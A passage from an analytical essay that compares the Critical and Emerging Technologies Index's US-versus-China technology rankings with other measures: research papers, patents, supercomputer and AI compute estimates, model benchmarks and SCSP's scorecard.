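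The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index also attributes American performance largely to economic resources and human capital. Both are pillars in every sector, so this claim is easier to check against the data. Multiplying pillar weights by sector weights gives Human Capital 20 percent of the Index and Economic Resources 17.25 percent. A country with perfect scores on both would get about 37 of the 100 possible points from them. But the United States trails China on human capital in AI and biotechnology, and on economic resources in semiconductors, so a good deal of its lead must come from other pillars, such as chip design.

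### Europe and the advice on allies

Europe does much better as a single entry than any of its members alone. It ranks third in AI, biotechnology and quantum, and fourth in space, almost level with Russia. Its weakness in semiconductors, the sector with the largest weight, lowers its overall score. There it trails the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. *Das Rennen um die Zukunftstechnologien* (Filip, 2025), a note for the Austrian Economic Chamber, also describes Europe's semiconductor deficit as especially large, and places Europe only just behind the leaders in quantum.

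The sources disagree about which countries "Europe" includes. Rosenbach and colleagues list seven, including Turkey, but Filip leaves Turkey out, as do Rosenbach and Giannone. This probably matters little, since Turkey ranks 21st. Leaving Switzerland out of the European score may matter more in biotechnology, since the main report names the Swiss company Novartis as one of Europe's biotechnology giants.

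The combined score reflects what the seven countries have in total, but doesn't show how much they can do together. Rosenbach and colleagues urge Europe to integrate its markets, coordinate its political institutions and make more capital available to growing companies. They suggest a joint "AI Moonshot Fund" as one way to start.

The Index's main advice for the United States is to work more closely with allies, especially Europe, Japan and South Korea. On the rough scale above, the United States and Europe together would have 150 points, twice China's 75. But adding the scores assumes perfect cooperation, and the chip supply chain is a better argument for alliances. The United States is strong in chip design but weaker in manufacturing, where Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are strong. Washington has also relied on Japan and the Netherlands to help keep advanced chips from China. However,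 its partners' interests don't fully match its own, since leading Japanese and South Korean chip companies depend heavily on sales to China.

Export controls are costly for American companies too. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from restrictions on its H20 chip, or about 4.2 percent of its annual revenue. Rosenbach and colleagues worry more about makers of chipmaking equipment, which can't replace lost Chinese sales as quickly. They see a case for a "tech fund" that would share the risk as these companies look for customers elsewhere.

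They also want Washington to reverse its "volatile actions on trade" and end its clashes with universities, and they warn that cuts to academic research funding could make the country lose talent. The concern is reasonable, but it isn't based on the scores, which mostly predate the 2025 cuts. If the cuts lead to fewer American research papers, the effect should appear in the Human Capital scores of a later edition.

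## How the Index compares with other measurements

The Index ranks the United States first in every sector, but China leads on several other measures of the same technologies. Most of the difference comes from what each measure counts.

### Research papers

The Index contrasts most sharply with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), the institute's own account of its December 2025 update, China leads in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight. The tracker compares countries by their share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers on each technology. The latest figures cover 2020 to 2024.

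In the tally of 66 to 8, a technology where China has slightly more top papers than the United States counts as much as one where it has several times as many. Some of the 74 technologies, such as geoengineering and electric batteries, are outside the Index's five sectors.

The Index can use the institute's data and still put the United States first because papers are a small part of its scores. In AI, they make up the whole Human Capital pillar, which has a fifth of the sector's weight. In semiconductors, biotechnology and space, they make up about half of that pillar. A few other pillars, such as vaccine research and quantum sensing, also use paper counts. Papers account for roughly a sixth of the Index, assuming the sub-metrics within a pillar count equally. The rest comes from measures such as money, market share and installed capacity.

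Suppose, hypothetically, that China scored 1 on every paper count and the United States scored 0.5. China would gain about 8 points on the United States overall. Chip Design and Tools alone is worth 11.4 points, so if the United States scored 1 there and China scored 0.25, that would cancel China's gain.

The institute describes the tracker as a measure of research performance, not of a country's overall strength, and as an early sign of future capability. Papers usually come years before products, so the tracker may be the better guide to where China is heading. The Index's market shares are better evidence of current strength, since a country can produce most of the leading papers on chips and still have to buy chip design software abroad.

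The 2025 update also casts doubt on using papers as a proxy for talent. The institute found that the United States now employs the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most cited papers across all 74 technologies, with China and the European Union close together in second place. This holds for both the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent of papers. The institute relied on profiles in ORCID, an online registry, so it may undercount researchers in countries where fewer of them keep a profile.

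### Patents

In *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) collected almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and examined those in the 14 technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, including AI, space and biotechnology. Universities filed 27 percent of the Chinese patents in these fields but only 3.3 percent of the American ones (Ostertag, 2026, *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier*). State-owned companies and government bodies accounted for 4 percent of the Chinese total (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus*, Fortune).

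These figures complicate the Index's explanation for the American lead. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to decentralization and associate China with central planning. But in the patent data, Chinese invention is also spread across many institutions. Lerner and colleagues describe the government as coordinating research more than carrying it out. They also found that fewer than one in ten of the Chinese patents involved an inventor with American experience or training, so returning talent can explain only a small part of the boom.

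A high university share of patents doesn't prove that Chinese universities are more inventive than American ones. An American university may publish its research or pass it to a company that files the patent, in which case the patent is counted as the company's.

The Index uses patent counts in biotechnology and semiconductors, so it would overrate China in those fields if many Chinese patents were worthless, as critics often argue. Lerner and colleagues applied four text-based measures of quality and found no decline in Chinese patents relative to American ones. For example, the share of Chinese patents with "disruptive" technical language rose from under 2 percent in the early 1990s to 16 percent by 2022, compared with roughly 20 percent in the United States. Text is only indirect evidence of quality, because a patent can describe a new idea that nobody ever uses.

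The Index's semiconductor data count patents by country of filing, regardless of the filer's nationality, so an American company that files for a patent in China raises China's score for human capital.

The Index doesn't count patents in its AI sector, though doing so would help China's score. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents in both countries. About 97 percent of the patents it selected concerned AI, and it found about 91 percent of all the AI patents. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research center on the Chinese economy, adds that Chinese inventors cite frontier American research far more than American inventors cite Chinese work. This suggests that China files more AI patents but still depends heavily on American ideas.

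### Computing power

The Index measures computing power by the number of supercomputers a country has on the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results. The TOP500 ranks machines by how quickly they solve a very large set of equations, but the Index only counts them, so the first-ranked machine adds as much to a country's score as the 500th.

Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the Index's supercomputer counts "overlook total computing resources and AI-specific compute capacity" and that estimates of total computing power might be more useful. They kept the counts because most of those estimates covered only the United States and China.

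The table compares TOP500 counts with estimates of AI computing power. The counts come from CDRinfo, the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The estimates come from the research group Epoch AI's data on AI clusters and its *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Measurement | Date | United States | China |
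|---|---|---|---|
| Systems on the TOP500 | November 2019 | 118 | 227 |
| Systems on the TOP500 | June 2026 | 162 | 30 |
| Systems on the TOP500 | November 2026 | 163 | 18 |
| Share of performance of AI clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |

With the 2019 counts, China would score 1 on the Index's Computing Power pillar and the United States about 0.52. With the November 2026 counts, the United States would score 1 and China about 0.11. That change alone would move the overall result about 5 points toward the United States. (This assumes that the lowest country has no listed systems.)

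TechSpot (2026) attributes the nine-tenths drop in China's TOP500 entries to worsening relations with the United States, which led Beijing to stop submitting its most capable systems in 2023. The TOP500 therefore understates how many supercomputers China has, by an amount that can't be determined from the list.

China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that uses Chinese-designed chips. It is about a fifth faster than the American machine El Capitan on the main test. AI work mostly uses less precise arithmetic, which specialized chips do much faster, but LineShine seems to have none of them, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It placed fourth on a test that allows lower precision, with less than half of El Capitan's speed. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's top ranking might reflect Beijing's wish to show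 self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

The larger problem is that the list omits the data centers where most AI computing now happens. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low turnover to AI data centers, which are taking the new hardware.

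Epoch AI's estimates cover this computing more directly, but they also have gaps. The May 2025 figures come from a database of individual clusters, while the October 2026 figures come from customs records and domestic chip production, so the difference between them is not evidence that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information about China's systems is so limited.

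Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 AI chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 12 percent. Even at the top of the smuggling range, its share would be about 17 percent.

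The Index is right that the United States is far ahead in computing power. It is less reliable on who comes second. Rosenbach and colleagues describe China and Europe as similar, but in Epoch AI's cluster data China has 15 percent of the total and Germany and France have only marginal shares. Supercomputer counts make Europe look much stronger in AI than it is, and China weaker by comparison.

Counting data centers wouldn't solve the problem. Stanford HAI found that the United States hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, but their sizes vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

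### Remote access and the November 2026 chip rule

A chip's location doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of these systems from other countries through cloud services. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gains computing power that a count by location would credit to Malaysia. Counting by owner gives a third result. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

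A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this kind of access. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). If the rule works, Chinese companies will have to rely more on chips inside China.

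Domestic production is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The rule's effect is hard to predict because it depends on enforcement and on how much computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad.

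### AI models and data

The Index compares AI models using HELM Lite, a set of tests that Stanford researchers released in December 2023. It adds up the win rates of each country's top models, which favors countries with many of them. A country with one model that wins 90 percent of its comparisons gets 0.9, while a country with four models that each win 40 percent gets 1.6.

On this measure, France and China were far behind the United States, but the result for China is now badly out of date. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7 percentage points in the 2026 Stanford AI Index, down from 17.5–31.6 points in 2023, according to the website *US vs China*, which draws on the report and a public leaderboard. The range for 2023 suggests that it covers several tests, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

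By late 2026, American companies still had the best public models. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). The best Chinese models were some months behind, but Osmonbekov describes those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI as competitive with the leading American ones and cheaper. France's main contender, Mistral, released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in October 2026, The Next Web reported that month. But a model's size is weak evidence of its quality. Stanford HAI cites a model that matched Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters.

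Funding is a similarly loose guide to model quality. *US vs China* gives American private investment in AI in 2025 as $285.9 billion, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. If models improved in proportion to funding, China's models would be much further behind. The comparison leaves out some Chinese state funding, but this probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because the amount Rosenbach and colleagues added for 2023 was small. Funding may matter more for the size of an AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

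The Index's proxy for data is also doubtful. It counts internet users and broadband connections, so China leads largely because of its population. But an AI company in a small country can train on the same public web pages as one in China. The number of users matters more for companies that own popular apps and can learn from how people use them.

Rosenbach and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their talent proxy, since AI breakthroughs increasingly happen in start-ups and corporate labs that may not publish them. Talent, computing power, data and model accuracy together make up 60 percent of the AI score. Better measurements support the American lead in AI, but the order of the countries below the United States rests on weak ones.

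### Biotechnology

Rosenbach and colleagues think China has the most immediate chance of overtaking the United States in biotechnology. Newer evidence on papers and patents bears directly on this prediction, because patents make up 20 percent of the Index's biotechnology score and papers make up about 27.5 percent if sub-metrics count equally.

The Strategist writes that China's lead in high-impact research is still widening across the whole tracker. In novel antibiotics and antivirals, one of the research areas the Index uses to measure biotechnology talent, another Chinese institution took first place from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the 2025 update. Lerner and colleagues found that the quality of Chinese patents in critical technologies, which include biotechnology, has kept up as their number has grown.

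If these trends hold within biotechnology, updating the Index's data without changing its weights could easily put China first, because the American lead was narrow and depended partly on data from the pandemic.

Such a change would mainly reflect research and invention, and a country can lead in both and still bring few new medicines to patients. Clinical trials, drug approvals and licensing deals track that outcome more closely, but the Index covers them only through a count of COVID-19 vaccines developed or in trials. Western companies' purchases of Chinese cancer drugs in 2025 are a good sign for China, but the number of deals would overstate its independence, because a Chinese developer may license a drug when it needs a foreign partner to run late-stage trials and sell it.

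### The Special Competitive Studies Project's scorecard

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organization, has designed a scorecard that also covers several technologies but works quite differently. In its methodology paper, *The SCSP Tech Scorecard*, SCSP compares only the United States and China and assesses each technology in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, the market, talent and government policy.

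Analysts choose separate measurements for each technology and rate their importance as high, medium or low. They then score both countries from 1 to 5 on each measurement and judge which way the competition is moving. A weighted average gives each country a score for the category, and the country with the higher score leads.

| | The Index | SCSP's scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 25, plus Europe | United States and China |
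| Measurements | The same for every country in a sector | Chosen for each technology, with sources that can differ by country |
| Scoring | Formula applied to raw data | Expert ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Role of data quality | One factor in setting pillar weights | Measurements with low-confidence data get less weight |
| Trend | None | Expert judgment |
| Overall score | Yes | No |

SCSP gives no overall score because adding up the categories would require assumptions about how much each one matters. Instead, experts look at the five results and decide whether one country leads or the technology remains contested. The methodology paper neither supports nor contradicts the Index's ranking, because SCSP leaves verdicts on the United States and China to separate scorecards for each technology.

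Expert scoring would handle the TOP500 problem better, because analysts could use one source for American computing power and another for Chinese, and give less weight to figures they distrust. But outsiders can't easily check the result. Two panels of experts might disagree about whether China deserves a 3 or a 4 for talent, while anyone who applies the Index's formula to the same data should get the same score. SCSP tries to limit this disagreement with scoring rules and several experts, and it admits that some subjectivity remains.

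SCSP also presents the scorecard as a model for the work of a White House technology council that it wants the government to create. This gives SCSP a reason to promote the method, so published scores and ratings are especially important for judging it.
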